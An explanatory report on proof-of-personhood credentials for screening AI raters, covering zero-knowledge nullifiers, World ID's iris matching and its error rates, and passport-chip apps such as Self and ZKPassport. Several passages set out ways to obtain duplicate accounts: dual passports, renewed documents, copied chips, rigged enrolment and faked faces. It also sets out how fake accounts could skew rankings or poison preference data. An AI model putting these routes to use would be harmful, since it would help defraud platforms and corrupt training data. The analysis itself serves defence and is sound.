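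| Ben | 11 | 27 | 36 | 16 |
| Chloe | 19 | 3 | 12 | 42 |

Ana registers at the arena, which stores 28. A week later she tries again with a new email address and a VPN. Her phone computes 28 again, so the arena rejects her registration. If she alters the app to send 29, she cannot supply a valid proof, because none of the secrets behind the three commitments gives 29.

She can prove that she knows the secret behind her commitment, 32, without revealing that the secret is 5. Her phone picks a random number, say 8, and sends the remainder of 2^8, which is 21. The arena replies with a random challenge, say 2, and the phone answers with 8 + 2 × 5 = 18. The arena then checks that 2^18 and 21 × 32^2 leave the same remainder, which here is 25. An impostor could prepare an opening number that fits one challenge, but the arena chooses the challenge afterwards, so with 23 possible challenges the impostor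 would succeed about once in 23 attempts. Real systems use numbers so large that this chance is negligible. The phone keeps the 8 secret, so the answer 18 does not reveal the 5.

This short exchange would still reveal to the arena which commitment was Ana's. The full proof covers the whole list, and anyone who knows any one of the three secrets can produce it. It also ties the answer to the nullifier, so Ana cannot combine her commitment with someone else's code.

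The arena now holds 28, 36 and 12, and the chatbot company holds 17, 16 and 42. To discover that 28 and 17 belong to the same person, the companies would have to find the secret behind both numbers. Anyone can do that here by trying 23 numbers, but a real secret has far too many possible values. The issuer could remember that 32 is Ana's commitment and still not recognise her nullifiers. This protection covers only the codes, so the companies could still recognise her by her browser, her internet address, or a distinctive prompt she typed on both sites.

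Porcelli points out that when proofs are unlinkable across sites, a person who visits three sites counts as three people in the combined total, and nobody can correct the total without linking the sites. A developer who merges the arena's votes with the chatbot's ratings will therefore count Ana as two raters. The two platforms could avoid this by agreeing on a single purpose, but then they could recognise her on both.

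### When a platform accepts several issuers

The credential limit applies to each issuer separately. If Ana enrols with three issuers, she has three credentials with three different secrets, and an arena that accepts all three issuers will receive three different nullifiers from her. A platform that accepts k issuers may therefore admit one person up to k times.

Honest raters have little reason to enrol more than once, so the extra accounts mainly help attackers. With three issuers, 687 people could supply the 2,060 accounts that lifted a model from fifth place to first in the earlier example, and four people could supply the ten accounts needed to poison 0.5 per cent of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons.

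Adler and colleagues accept this weakness because a single issuer could shut people out or set terms that nobody could refuse. They argue that a limit of three credentials per person is much better than a hundred. That seems reasonable for a large public ranking but less so for a small dataset, where a few extra accounts can matter.

A platform can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same kind of document could also check whether another issuer has already accepted a particular one. Sharing scrambled identity numbers for this check would be unsafe, because an outsider could scramble every possible number and look for matches. A threshold pseudorandom function prevents this by splitting the scrambling key among several servers, a set number of which must take part in each calculation.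 *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) uses such a function in a registry for services that allow only one account per person. The check doesn't work between an issuer that photographs irises and one that reads passports, because they have no common data to compare.

### Ways of checking that someone is new

The cryptography does not help with the first step, enrolment. If the issuer adds a commitment for someone who does not exist, whoever holds its secret will pass the gate like any other rater. The main ways of checking applicants differ in whom or what a platform has to trust.

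| Check at enrolment | What the issuer looks at | What the platform must trust |
|---|---|---|
| State documents | Whether anyone has used this document before | The officials who issued it and the records they relied on |
| Biometrics | Whether this body matches anyone already enrolled | The scanners, the people who operate them and the accuracy of the matching |
| Vouching | Whether existing members confirm the applicant | The members' honesty and their knowledge of each other |
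| Simultaneous tests or gatherings | How many people take part at one moment | The organisers' count and the timing |

Documents have the advantage that states have already checked people's identities. EU law, for example, requires each member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet, and the identity data in it must be unique within that state. Porcelli's scheme builds on this. Ford is more sceptical, because officials usually issue a document on the basis of an earlier one, so a fraudster may need to deceive or bribe only one clerk in the chain. Someone with a genuine birth certificate and a genuine passport may also have a second set of papers.

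Biometric checks for duplicates become harder as the pool grows. Ford assumes a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 for iris recognition, which is low enough for unlocking a phone. In a database of a billion people, however, a newcomer's iris would match those of about 10,000 strangers. Even among the 477,322 users in the Chatbot Arena records, it would match about five. Aadhaar, India's national identity system, therefore records two irises and ten fingerprints, and flags an applicant as a possible duplicate only if several of them match an existing record. Ford warns that a corrupt operator could exploit this by enrolling invented measurements with one real fingerprint, because that fingerprint alone would be enough to pass later checks.

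Vouching has a more basic flaw. Friends who have heard someone play the piano can confirm that the person plays, but they cannot confirm that the person has no second identity. Ford argues that social trust works for things people can observe and fails for the absence of things that are easy to hide. Someone can ask one group of acquaintances to vouch for a first account and, months later, ask a different group to vouch for a second. Duniter, software for community currencies that pay each member an income, relies on members certifying one another. According to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025), it limits fake accounts through rules about the network of certifications, time constraints and a licence. Such rules can slow a cheat down, but a patient cheat can keep renewing two accounts.

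Gatherings rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. At what Ford calls a pseudonym party, people enter an enclosed space before a fixed deadline, and the organisers then close the entrances. Attendees leave one at a time, and each has one code scanned. Nobody shows an identity document, and masks are allowed. The organisers publish the codes, and anyone who watched or filmed the event can compare the number of codes with the size of the crowd. If several towns use the same deadline, their gatherings meet Douceur's condition that a test must take place everywhere at the same moment.

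A worldwide deadline would fall in the middle of the night for some people, so Ford considers dividing the world into about three regions, but determined people near a border could then get two tokens. He also worries that organisers could invent an event and fake the video, so he proposes sending secret witnesses from other towns.

Schemes that assign identities to small groups, online or in person, have a different problem because they must allow absences. If an identity stays valid with attendance at only half of its meetings, one hired helper can maintain two identities by attending for each in turn.

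Ford concludes that pseudonym parties are currently the only plausible method that satisfies his four goals of inclusion, equality, security and privacy. He co-invented them, and he calls his comparison informal and in many ways subjective. Pseudonym parties may be too inconvenient for a rating platform because people have to attend in person. Chatbot Arena's users cast an average of 3.5 votes each, and few people would travel to a park to cast that many.

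### Limits in theory

Douceur's proof concerned computers. Mukherjee, Schmitt and two co-authors (2023) make a related claim about people, which they call the Ghost Trilemma. They argue that a fully decentralised system cannot verify a user's sentience, location and uniqueness all at once. Sentience here means that the user is a real human, location that they are where they claim to be, and uniqueness that they are not sharing or faking credentials.

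Even some pairs of properties are difficult to verify together. A system can estimate where a device is by timing a signal's round trip in milliseconds. A human needs much longer to answer a question, so the answer does not show that the human is next to the device. A system can verify humanness and uniqueness at the same time, but the person can sell the unique identifier immediately afterward. The uniqueness check usually stays valid for longer than the check that a human was there.

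Mukherjee and Schmitt call the trilemma a rule of thumb and only sketch a proof. The trilemma also does not apply to systems that trust an outside authority, which include every scheme with an issuer. But a trusted issuer does not by itself stop people from selling their accounts. Location matters when a developer wants the preferences of people in a particular country, or when a labelling company excludes whole countries, as Scale AI did.

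*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) replaces informal requirements with exact definitions of resistance to Sybil attacks, proof of personhood with attributes such as age or affiliation, and unlinkability. The definitions follow a standard method in cryptography, which starts with an imaginary, perfectly honest party that does the protocol's job. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more against it than against the imaginary party. The paper also includes efficient protocols that meet these definitions.

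The framework adds a second type of credential, which people issue to each other to record a real relationship. In an example from LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action*, Alice wants contributor access to a software project. She presents her personhood credential together with one that Bob has signed, confirming that they know each other and that she contributes to open-source software. A rating platform could use the same combination to find nurses to judge medical answers. Bob's signature adds to Alice's reputation, but the evidence that she has enrolled only once still comes from the issuer of her personhood credential.

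Security proofs of this kind assume that the issuer's decision was right, and they cannot show who will use the credential later. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that personhood checks limit how many new identities can be created but do not determine what it costs to gather influence after people are admitted. The checks' guarantees hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share their credentials and automated agents cannot generate them.

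## World ID: one account per iris

World ID is a personhood credential. At its strongest level, the issuer checks for duplicates by comparing people's irises. Alex Blania and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind it. According to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*, the project launched in 2023 as a cryptocurrency called Worldcoin and gave people tokens in exchange for an iris scan. It is now called World, though some of its documents still use the old name.

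### From an eye to a code

To enrol, according to Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a person installs the World App on a phone, finds a ball-shaped scanner called an Orb, and lets it scan their irises. The Orb also checks that it is scanning a live human. It is hard to judge how well this check works, because World's published error rates cover only the comparison of irises. The research firm Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* raises objections, including that iris scanning is hackable, although the vendor claims to have designed the Orb to work even when people try to cheat it.

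WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter from World's whitepaper of about 2023, describes how the Orb photographs both eyes in near-infrared light and how software processes the images. A neural network labels every pixel as pupil, iris, eyelash and so on, and the software discards images that are blurred or show eyes not open wide enough. It then unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, which removes differences in distance, pupil size and head tilt.

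Next, the software moves a small wave-shaped filter called a Gabor filter across the rectangle. At each point on a grid, the filter's response gives two bits that roughly record whether the texture there contains a line and whether it contains an edge. The result is an iris code of more than 10,000 bits. Brightness and blur barely change the code, because the bits record the texture's position rather than its strength.

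The software compares two codes by their Hamming distance, the proportion of bits that differ. For example, 1011001110 and 1001001010 differ in two places out of ten, so their distance is 0.2. In practice, the software leaves out the bits that eyelids or lashes hide, and tries several rotations to find the best fit.

Two images of the same eye rarely give identical codes. In World's tests, the median distance was about 0.08 for images from the same session and about 0.2 for images from separate enrolments, often weeks apart. Codes from different eyes are about 0.45 apart on average after the software picks the best rotation. According to the whitepaper, the chance that two different eyes come closer than 0.38 is 1.6 in 10 million, while distances between images of the same eye generally stay below 0.3. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.38 therefore separates returning people from new ones.

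### Comparing one newcomer with everyone

A single comparison is very reliable, but each newcomer has to pass millions of them. If N people have enrolled and p is the chance that the software mistakes two strangers for the same person, then

P(wrongful match) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ N × p

The approximation holds as long as N × p is small. Claw Times, citing Yahoo Tech, put the number of verified people at nearly 18 million in April 2026. With an error rate of one in a billion, a newcomer would have a 1.8 per cent chance of a false match. People who enrolled earlier faced a lower risk because the database was smaller, but about 162,000 of them would have been wrongly turned away by the time enrolment reached 18 million. At a billion people, the same error rate would turn away 63 per cent of newcomers.

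World's whitepaper considers three sets of published or estimated error rates for a single eye. One comes from John Daugman, who introduced the iris code in 1993, and another from an algorithm by the Japanese company NEC. The third is World's own cautious early estimate for scans made outdoors. The issuer must also decide whether to treat a newcomer as a duplicate if either eye matches or only if both do.

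With the either-eye rule, the chance of a wrongful match roughly doubles from p to 2p. Even at Daugman's rate, 98 per cent of newcomers would be wrongly rejected once 18 million people had enrolled. With the both-eyes rule, the chance falls to p². The whitepaper concludes that the either-eye rule stops working at a few million users and that World needs the both-eyes rule to enrol billions.

The price is a higher risk of admitting someone twice. If q is the chance that the software fails to recognise one eye it has seen before, a returning person slips past the either-eye rule with probability q², but past the both-eyes rule with probability of about 2q, because a miss in one eye is enough. At 18 million enrolled, the both-eyes rule gives these results:

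| Source of the single-eye rates | Strangers' eyes confused (p) | Same eye missed (q) | Newcomers wrongly turned away | Returning people admitted again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman | 1.1 in 10 million | 0.014% | 1 in 4.6 million | 1 in 3,600 |
| NEC algorithm | 1 in 100 million | 4.5% | 1 in 560 million | 1 in 11 |
| World's early estimate | 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 100 |

The calculation assumes that errors in the left and right eyes are independent, which is probably not entirely true, because poor light or a squint can spoil both images.

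The last column does not depend on how many people have enrolled, because a cheat can be caught only by a match with their own earlier code. Missing a second registration is the more serious error for a rating platform, because it gives someone an extra vote. Still, collecting accounts this way would be slow. Getting the 2,060 accounts from the earlier ranking example would take more than seven million visits to an Orb at Daugman's rates, or about 23,000 at NEC's. Deliberate disguise might succeed more often than these rates suggest, since a cheat has to spoil the match for only one eye, but paying other people for their accounts would almost certainly be easier.

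### How good are World's own figures?

The whitepaper gives World's false-match rate as 1 in 40 trillion. With 18 million people enrolled, a newcomer's risk of being wrongly turned away would then be about 1 in 2.2 million, and only about four people would have been wrongly turned away so far. Even with a billion enrolled, the risk would be 1 in 40,000.

That rate was probably calculated rather than measured. The theoretical chance that two different eyes come closer than 0.38 is 1.6 in 10 million, and squaring it gives 1 in 39 trillion. This again assumes that errors in a person's two eyes are independent.

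World's tests are far too small to confirm such a rate. WorldDAO reports that in one test the software classified 2.5 million pairs of iris images from 303 people without a mistake. If the pairs had been independent, this result would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below about 1.2 in a million. But 303 people form only 45,753 different pairs, so most of the comparisons repeated the same people with different images. World acknowledges that it needs larger and more diverse datasets. Worldcoin's *IRIS PERFORMANCE CARD* covers a harder test, with indoor and outdoor images, but it had only 98 subjects, mostly paid participants rather than users in the field.

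NIST, the US standards institute, ran independent tests of iris-recognition algorithms in 2018. The most accurate algorithm, searching a database of 160,000 people, missed about 1 in 150 enrolled people when set to wrongly match 1 stranger in 1,000. At the same setting, it would wrongly match roughly 11 per cent of strangers if the database held 18 million people. The tests did not use the Orb, and algorithms have had eight years to improve, but the results show that both kinds of error can be much more common than in World's small trials.

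In practice, an operator would tighten the match threshold. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* points out that a system that searches a whole database must use a stricter threshold than one that checks a single claimed identity. A small change in the threshold can greatly reduce false matches. By the whitepaper's figures, the distance between two unrelated codes differs from the average by more than 0.05 in about 1 pair in 2,000, but by more than 0.07 in only about 1 in 170,000. Multiplying by N is therefore correct only if p is the error rate at the threshold actually in use. If a quoted rate already allows for the size of the database, as it may, multiplying by N counts that size twice. A stricter threshold also makes it more likely that a returning person can register again undetected.

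World can improve the software without asking everyone back to an Orb. It can compare a newcomer with the old codes using the old method and with the newer codes using the new one. The old set then stops growing, and people in it still can't register again after the method changes. But if the old method had an error rate of one in a billion per comparison, checking against 18 million old codes would still lead World to wrongly reject 1.8 per cent of newcomers, however good the new method was. To remove that risk, World would have to recompute the old codes, which requires the original images or a new scan.

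### Where the codes go

An issuer that checks passports can scramble each passport number and look for an exact match. This does not work for irises because two scans of the same eye differ in about a fifth of their bits, so their scrambled versions would be entirely different. The issuer has to keep the iris codes in a form that lets it measure how similar they are.

At first, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, Tools for Humanity ran the comparison on its own server. World then moved to secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. A simple version splits the secret bit 1 into the numbers 4, 9 and 8, which add up to 21, and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Each party gets one number, which on its own could belong to a 0 or a 1. To add two secret values, each party adds its own numbers.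 Comparing two secret bits also requires multiplication, for which the parties must exchange masked messages. At the end, they reveal only whether the newcomer matches someone already registered.

Doing this for millions of codes, each with thousands of bits, is slow. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) proposes faster protocols for World ID and for aid distribution by the Red Cross. Two of its five co-authors work for the Worldcoin Foundation. World told Forrester that three entities outside World and Tools for Humanity now hold the encrypted pieces, and that both contracts and technology prevent them from sharing the data. World also says that the Orb sends the images to the user's phone and deletes its own copy.

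These measures protect the codes but do not make enrolment decisions more reliable. Those decisions still depend on the Orb, which WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes as the system's only trusted component. Anyone who gained full control of an Orb could in principle submit invented codes. A random code would easily pass the comparison because it would differ from the enrolled codes about as much as a real new person's code would.

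### World ID 4.0

Once the Orb has approved someone, their phone can prove that they belong to the group of enrolled people, much as Ana's did at the arena. Earlier versions tied the credential to the phone used at enrolment. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that version 4.0, which World presented on 17 April 2026, replaced this with an account that works on several devices.

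The account is an entry in a public register and can have several keys. Coinlive reports that users can replace or revoke a key, and can appoint a recovery agent in case they lose access. Without these options, someone who lost their only key would have to stay locked out or enrol again, and the Orb is supposed to refuse a second enrolment. Additional keys also make an account easier to share, which affects who controls it but not the limit of one account per person.

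Version 4.0 also introduced what World calls one-time nullifiers, each of which an application should accept only once. According to *Crate world_id_primitives*, the documentation for the World ID protocol's code, the nullifier still depends on the user, the application and the action, so the application can still recognise when someone repeats an action, as it did with Ana's second registration.

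The arena itself has to check that each World ID opens only one account. Worldcoin's *Add World ID to your app* tells developers to send each proof from their own server to World's verification service, store the nullifier with the action, and reject any pair already in the database. After Ana opens a rater account this way, she can sign in later with a session proof, which shows that she is using the same World ID.

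The arena must not accept a session proof for opening an account, because session proofs come with a different code, a session nullifier, which World ID warns does not guarantee uniqueness.

An arena could instead define a separate action for every comparison. Each person would get one vote per comparison, without needing an account. The votes would be harder to link to each other, because Ana would have a new nullifier each time. But the arena could no longer cap her total votes or detect that she always prefers the longer answer.

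According to Worldcoin, a developer who switches to a different level of proof must create a new action. The new action changes everyone's nullifier, as a new purpose text would, so the arena should close its old accounts when it switches.

### Orb, passport and selfie

World offers three main levels of proof, and each application chooses which to require, according to Worldcoin's developer guide, *Add World ID to your app*. Only the Orb check is meant to show that a person has not enrolled before.

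| Level | What the user shows | Does it establish uniqueness? |
|---|---|---|
| Orb | Irises that match nobody already enrolled | Yes, subject to the error rates above |
| Passport | A valid government passport, read through its chip | No, only that the passport is genuine; a person may hold two |
| Selfie | A live face in front of the camera | No |

A website that advertises "World ID verification" may therefore have checked very little. World's product chief, Tiago Sada, admitted to TechCrunch that the selfie check "has limits", according to Claw Times. An arena that accepted any of the three levels would be no more secure than one that required only the selfie check.

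An older edition of Worldcoin's *Proof of Personhood* advises developers to choose the least demanding credential that costs more to attack than the attacker would gain. Checking phone numbers is enough to protect something worth a few cents, but not a promotion worth $250. Another edition recommends the Orb wherever users have a financial incentive, which would include every paid rating pool.

The rule is harder to apply to a public ranking, where a single extra account is worth almost nothing but a few thousand together may be worth a lot. Suppose first place is worth $100,000 to a company and reaching it takes 2,060 accounts. Each account is then worth about $49 on average, so a credential that costs $30 would not deter the attacker.

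### Who uses it and who pays

World ID has verified nearly 18 million people, about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. If the 477,322 users in the Chatbot Arena records had enrolled at that rate, about a thousand of them could have voted with an Orb credential. People who try new chatbots are probably more likely than average to have one, but an arena that required the Orb today would still lose most of its voters.

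Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to convince ordinary internet users to sign up. In April 2026, World announced new or expanded integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and the investment firm VanEck. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* describes the VanEck project as a pilot and a partnership with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as still in development. Zoom uses World ID to detect deepfakes, which requires checking that the right person is on the call, not counting how many people have joined. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that World added tools for banks in October.

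World has also had to look for income. By June 2026, according to Biometric Update, Tools for Humanity had announced layoffs in its team of 500. It planned to shrink its presence in most markets, concentrate on the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and adapt the Orb so that people could use it without staff. Regulators in several countries had objected to the iris scans.

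Under the new business model, users pay nothing, but applications may owe one fee for the credential and another for the protocol. Catenaa's *World ID expands with Tinder, Zoom features* reports that World will probably charge by the number of monthly active users. This would suit a labelling company with full-time raters better than an arena whose visitors come once. If the fees totalled a hypothetical ten cents per user, the arena would pay about three cents a vote for a visitor who cast 3.5 votes, while the labelling company would pay a hundredth of a cent per rating for a contractor who rated 1,000 answers in a month.

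Altman's role also creates a conflict of interest for public rankings, though this is not evidence of misconduct. He heads OpenAI, whose models compete in the rankings, and he co-founded the company that would help decide who may vote. World is making the protocol's code open source, which lets outsiders inspect how it handles proofs. They would still have to audit the Orbs to rule out invented enrolments.

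### World ID in the collection of AI training data

Two projects have proposed using World ID to make sure AI training data comes from people. Chainlink's *PureSapiens* presents a prototype by the developer Silas Ashar. Users verify themselves with World ID and then chat with AI models. The software attaches each user's nullifier to the chat, encrypts the chat and stores it on a distributed file network. Several independent computers then remove personal information, summarise the chat and score its value for training. They must agree before the system records the chat as training data on a blockchain.

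The prototype collects conversations, but a platform could attach nullifiers to preference data, such as comparisons between answers, in the same way. It could then limit how many records each person contributes, or remove everything from a rater who turned out to be cheating. World ID guarantees only that someone with a World ID opened the session. That person could still paste in text from a chatbot, so Ashar is wrong to claim that World ID guarantees human origin.

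HUMAN Protocol, a labelling network that draws on the CAPTCHA service hCaptcha, proposed a partnership with World to offer "internet-scale labeling powered by verified human contributors". It suggested combining several kinds of identity check to make each attack more expensive. The proposal outlines joint hackathons and three phases of development, but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out. Its writer says they put it together quickly with a language model.

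Neither project shows a major AI laboratory or rating platform using World ID to admit raters, and none of the integrations World announced in April has that purpose. Publicly known screening of raters takes other forms. Mercor hired Persona to check its contractors' identities, and Arena's current policy does not mention identity checks. Labelling firms rarely publish how they vet workers, so a company could be testing World ID without announcing it.

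## Passport checks: one account per document

Passport checks use existing equipment, whereas World had to build its own scanners before it could enrol anyone. Most states issue passports with a signed chip that an ordinary phone can read. *Zero-knowledge proofs of identity using electronic passports*, an article by the developers of the app Proof of Passport, puts the number of issuing countries above 172. *Passport Verifier*, the code documentation for a similar app, ZKPassport, gives a count of over 140. ZKPassport and Self, the successor to Proof of Passport, both turn the chip's data into a zero-knowledge proof for a website.

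### What the chip holds

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standard for electronic passports, Doc 9303. Trail of Bits' *The cryptography behind electronic passports* (2025) explains that the chip contains a small filesystem with numbered data groups. Every electronic passport must have data group 1, which repeats details from the photo page such as the name, nationality, date of birth, passport number and expiry date, and data group 2, which holds the photo. Some also hold fingerprints or iris images, but a device needs authorisation from the issuing state to read them, so the photo is the only biometric a phone app can use.

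To read the chip, a phone has to be within about 15 centimetres and needs a key, which it works out from the passport number, date of birth and expiry date at the bottom of the photo page. A stranger therefore can't normally read the chip by walking past its owner, but anyone who holds the open passport for a moment can read everything on the chip except the fingerprints and irises.

The state protects the data with a chain of signatures. It runs each data group through a one-way function to get a short code called a hash, then signs the list of hashes with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in a certificate, which the state has signed with a second, more closely guarded key. The certificate for that second key is the country's root certificate. Some states publish theirs, and ICAO maintains a master list.

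If a forger changes the birth date in data group 1, the group's hash no longer matches the list. If the forger corrects the list, the state's signature is no longer valid for it. If the forger signs the new list with a key they generated, no certificate connects that key to the country's root. To succeed, the forger would need one of the state's private keys.

According to *Passport Verifier*, states usually replace their passport-signing keys every few weeks or months and their root keys every three to five years. Old certificates must stay valid for as long as any passport depends on them, so an app must accept many certificates from each country. If its list of root certificates is out of date, it will turn away people with new passports.

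### From the chip to the arena

In January 2025, zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, began reviewing Self. In the version it examined, Ana would use her passport to join the arena as follows.

1. Her phone reads the data groups, the signed list of hashes and the certificate from the chip.
2. Software puts these through a circuit, a set of equations that does the work of a program in a form that a zero-knowledge proof can cover. The circuit recomputes the hashes, checks the state's signature on them, and checks that the signing certificate leads back to a root certificate on Self's list.
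3. Her phone generates a secret. Self adds a commitment to the secret and the passport data to a public Merkle tree, and records a code that marks this passport as used.
4. When the arena asks for a proof, Ana's app shows that one of the commitments in the tree is hers and that the passport behind it meets the arena's conditions. The arena might require that she is over 18, or that she is a citizen of a particular country.
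5. The arena receives the proof, the facts she agreed to disclose and a nullifier.

Checking the signatures takes a lot of computing, so Self does it once per passport rather than once per website. Even so, an early Proof of Passport circuit took only about four seconds on a recent iPhone. Safe Research, a team that develops software for cryptocurrency accounts, tried ZKPassport and reported in *ZKPassport* (2025) that a whole request took less than a minute on modern phones.

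Accounts differ on where Self does these calculations. In the version that zkSecurity audited, the phone sent the passport data to Amazon's cloud for processing in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that the cloud company is not supposed to be able to look into. The audit found that the app did not check whether it was connected to a genuine sealed environment. Google describes a similar arrangement in its own cloud. But the developer guide from Celo, the blockchain network on which Self can record its results, says that the phone generates the proof and the document data never leaves it. Self may have changed its design between these accounts. The difference matters to raters because they also have to trust any cloud service that handles their passport data.

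### How each system derives its nullifier

Self computes one code when Ana registers her passport and another when she joins a platform:

registration code = H(signed passport data)

platform nullifier = H(Ana's secret, the platform's purpose)

H stands for a one-way function. The registration code depends only on the passport, so it is the same every time she scans it, and Self rejects any second attempt to register it. Without this code, she could register one passport with fifty secrets and get fifty nullifiers at the arena. The platform nullifier works like the one in the earlier example with the secrets 5, 11 and 19.

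Anyone who has read the chip in Ana's passport can compute her registration code and discover that she uses Self, and so can the state that issued the passport if it keeps a copy of the signed data. Neither can compute her nullifier at the arena without her secret. But in the version zkSecurity examined, users could not recover a lost secret. If Ana lost hers, she could not register the same passport again and would probably have had to wait for a new one. Self planned to add a way of recovering access.

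ZKPassport gives each website an identifier that stays the same whenever someone uses the same document. According to a copy of its developer documentation, the identifier depends by default on the website's domain name, but a developer can tie it to a narrower purpose.

If such an identifier came only from the document and the domain name, the issuing state could recompute it for any website. TACEO, a privacy software company, offers a remedy similar to the registry by Vozda and colleagues, in which several servers each hold part of a key. TACEO says it designed its network together with ZKPassport. Proof of Passport's developers discuss a weakness of this technique in *Privacy preserving nullifiers for proof of identity applications*. If a state secretly obtained enough parts of the key, it could identify every user without anyone noticing.

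The same article proposes using a private key that some passport chips can sign messages with and that never leaves the chip. The nullifier would then be a hash of the chip's signature on a fixed message, and the state could not recompute that hash unless it had kept a copy of the key. However, older passports have no such key. Some chips also use a signature method that gives a different result each time, so the same passport would produce a new nullifier at every attempt.

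World ID also accepts passports, but it relies on the Orb, not the passport, to show that a user is new.

### One person with several documents

All these codes are at best unique to a document, so a person with a second document can have a second code. *What we think about Proof of personhood based on biometrics passports* suggests that "ownership of a unique passport" would be a more accurate description than proof of humanity.

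Dual nationals are the clearest case. The US State Department confirms that a person may hold more than two nationalities. If Ana has a French and a Brazilian passport, each state has signed its own set of data about her, and neither set refers to the other. Safe Research writes that passport systems cannot prevent someone with several passports from registering several times, and Proof of Passport's developers list dual citizenship among the problems that are hard to fix. Celo's guide to Self states that "one person can verify once per flow", where a flow is the check that a platform sets up, but it gives no method for recognising someone with two passports. A developer should therefore read the claim as a limit of one registration per document.

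According to Global Rescue, a travel services company, some people with only one nationality can get two passports from their country.

Someone with both a passport and an identity card could also register twice. zkSecurity's second audit of Self, in June 2025, covered the addition of European identity cards. Self stores both kinds of registration in the same tree but labels passports with a 1 and identity cards with a 2. Because Self computes the registration code from the data on each document, Ana's passport and her card would give different codes. A third audit, in September 2025, covered Aadhaar, India's identity system, which also has a separate registration code. An arena that accepted every type of document could therefore admit an Indian rater once with a passport and again with Aadhaar. The arena can avoid much of this by accepting only one label, but it would then turn away people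 who have only a different document.

Renewal eventually gives nearly everyone a second document. Suppose Ana's passport expires in March 2030 and she gets a new one in September 2029. The new passport has a new number and new dates, so it produces a new code. Some countries let people keep the old passport, and even if a country cancels it, the signature on its chip remains valid. Proof of Passport's design checks the expiry date, but the old passport would pass for another six months. An account she opened with it would last even longer, unless the arena periodically asked its raters for a new proof.

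When an honest rater renews her passport, the arena no longer recognises her as the same person. Safe Research recommends letting users link the old document to the new one while both are valid. This would help honest raters keep their accounts, but it would not stop someone from getting a second account by leaving the documents unlinked.

A state can sign as many passports as it likes, including passports for people who don't exist. zkSecurity's first audit assumes that issuers are honest, and Proof of Passport's developers admit that a state could cheat. Neither ZKPassport nor Self can tell an invented citizen from a real one if the signature is genuine. A platform could ask raters to disclose the issuing country and look for a sudden rise in accounts from one country, or it could limit each country's share of the votes, but both measures would also affect honest raters.

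Galactica's *DApp specific HumanID* describes a code derived from a person's name, date of birth and citizenship instead of the document. The code stays the same when a document is renewed, and a passport and identity card from the same country should give the same code. But a dual national still gets two codes, and someone who changes their name gets a new one. Two people can also have the same code, in which case the platform would reject whoever registered second. If 10,000 citizens share a full name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, each has about a 37 per cent chance of sharing a birth date with at least one other.

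The simplest case for a developer is a pool that needs raters from only one country. If the developer accepts only that country's identity cards, nobody can register a second time with a passport or another country's documents. A person can still register again after renewing their card, but only once every several years.

### Why a copy can pass

Passive authentication checks the signatures on a passport's data, which proves that a state issued the data but not that the original chip is present. Trail of Bits points out that anyone who can read a passport's chip can copy the data to another chip, and the copy will pass because it has the same valid signature. A photograph of the passport page would not be enough to make such a copy, because the signature is only on the chip.

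A reader can detect a copied chip by testing for a private key that never leaves the original. In active authentication, the reader sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it with this key. The matching public key is in one of the signed data groups, so the state has vouched for it. A copy contains the public key but cannot produce the signature. Chip authentication, a newer method, uses a similar pair of keys, but the chip and the reader use their keys to agree on a new shared key for encrypting the rest of their communication, which a copy cannot do. This also prevents an attack that is possible with active authentication, in which someone passes the challenge to a genuine passport elsewhere and relays its signature back.

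In January 2025, Self supported only passive authentication and planned to add active authentication later. zkSecurity listed as a known limitation that anyone who had once scanned a passport could register it before its owner did, and the owner would then find it already used. Someone could therefore open accounts in a rating pool with the passport data of people who had never heard of the pool. Each account would still require data from a different passport, because each passport could be registered only once.

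The proof itself has to cover the chip test, or the platform has to trust whoever ran the test. Trail of Bits warns that attackers could still create their own proofs under the same scheme if only the official app tests the chip. Requiring the test would turn away people whose passports support neither method.

Some older passport chips are easier to read without permission because the key to their lock is easy to guess. Someone who records one exchange between the chip and a border scanner can try possible keys later. States may continue to issue passports with this lock until the end of 2027, so it could remain in use until the end of 2037.

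### What a face match adds

An app can also compare the person in front of the camera with the photo on the chip. ZKPassport introduced a private face match that does this. In a 2025 support thread, *What if someone scans your passport into their ZKPassport App?*, the developer of an experimental voting platform asked what would happen if someone briefly got hold of another person's passport and scanned it. Niall Cheetham of ZKPassport replied that scanned passports do not expire in the app, but a thief could not produce a proof with a face match.

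Cheetham cites no tests, and there seem to be no public independent figures on how often ZKPassport's face match accepts an AI-generated face. His claim is plausible for a thief who simply holds up the phone. It is less convincing for someone with an image generator, because anyone who has copied the chip also has the photo that the fake has to resemble. Stopping the fake then depends on the liveness check, which is meant to distinguish a living person from a picture, a recording or a video fed to the app in place of the camera image. In September 2025, before Cheetham's reply, Safe Research reported that ZKPassport had no liveness check by default and that Self and Rarimo, a third passport project, had none. Until someone publishes tests of the face match, a platform should treat it as an extra obstacle and not as a substitute for testing the chip.

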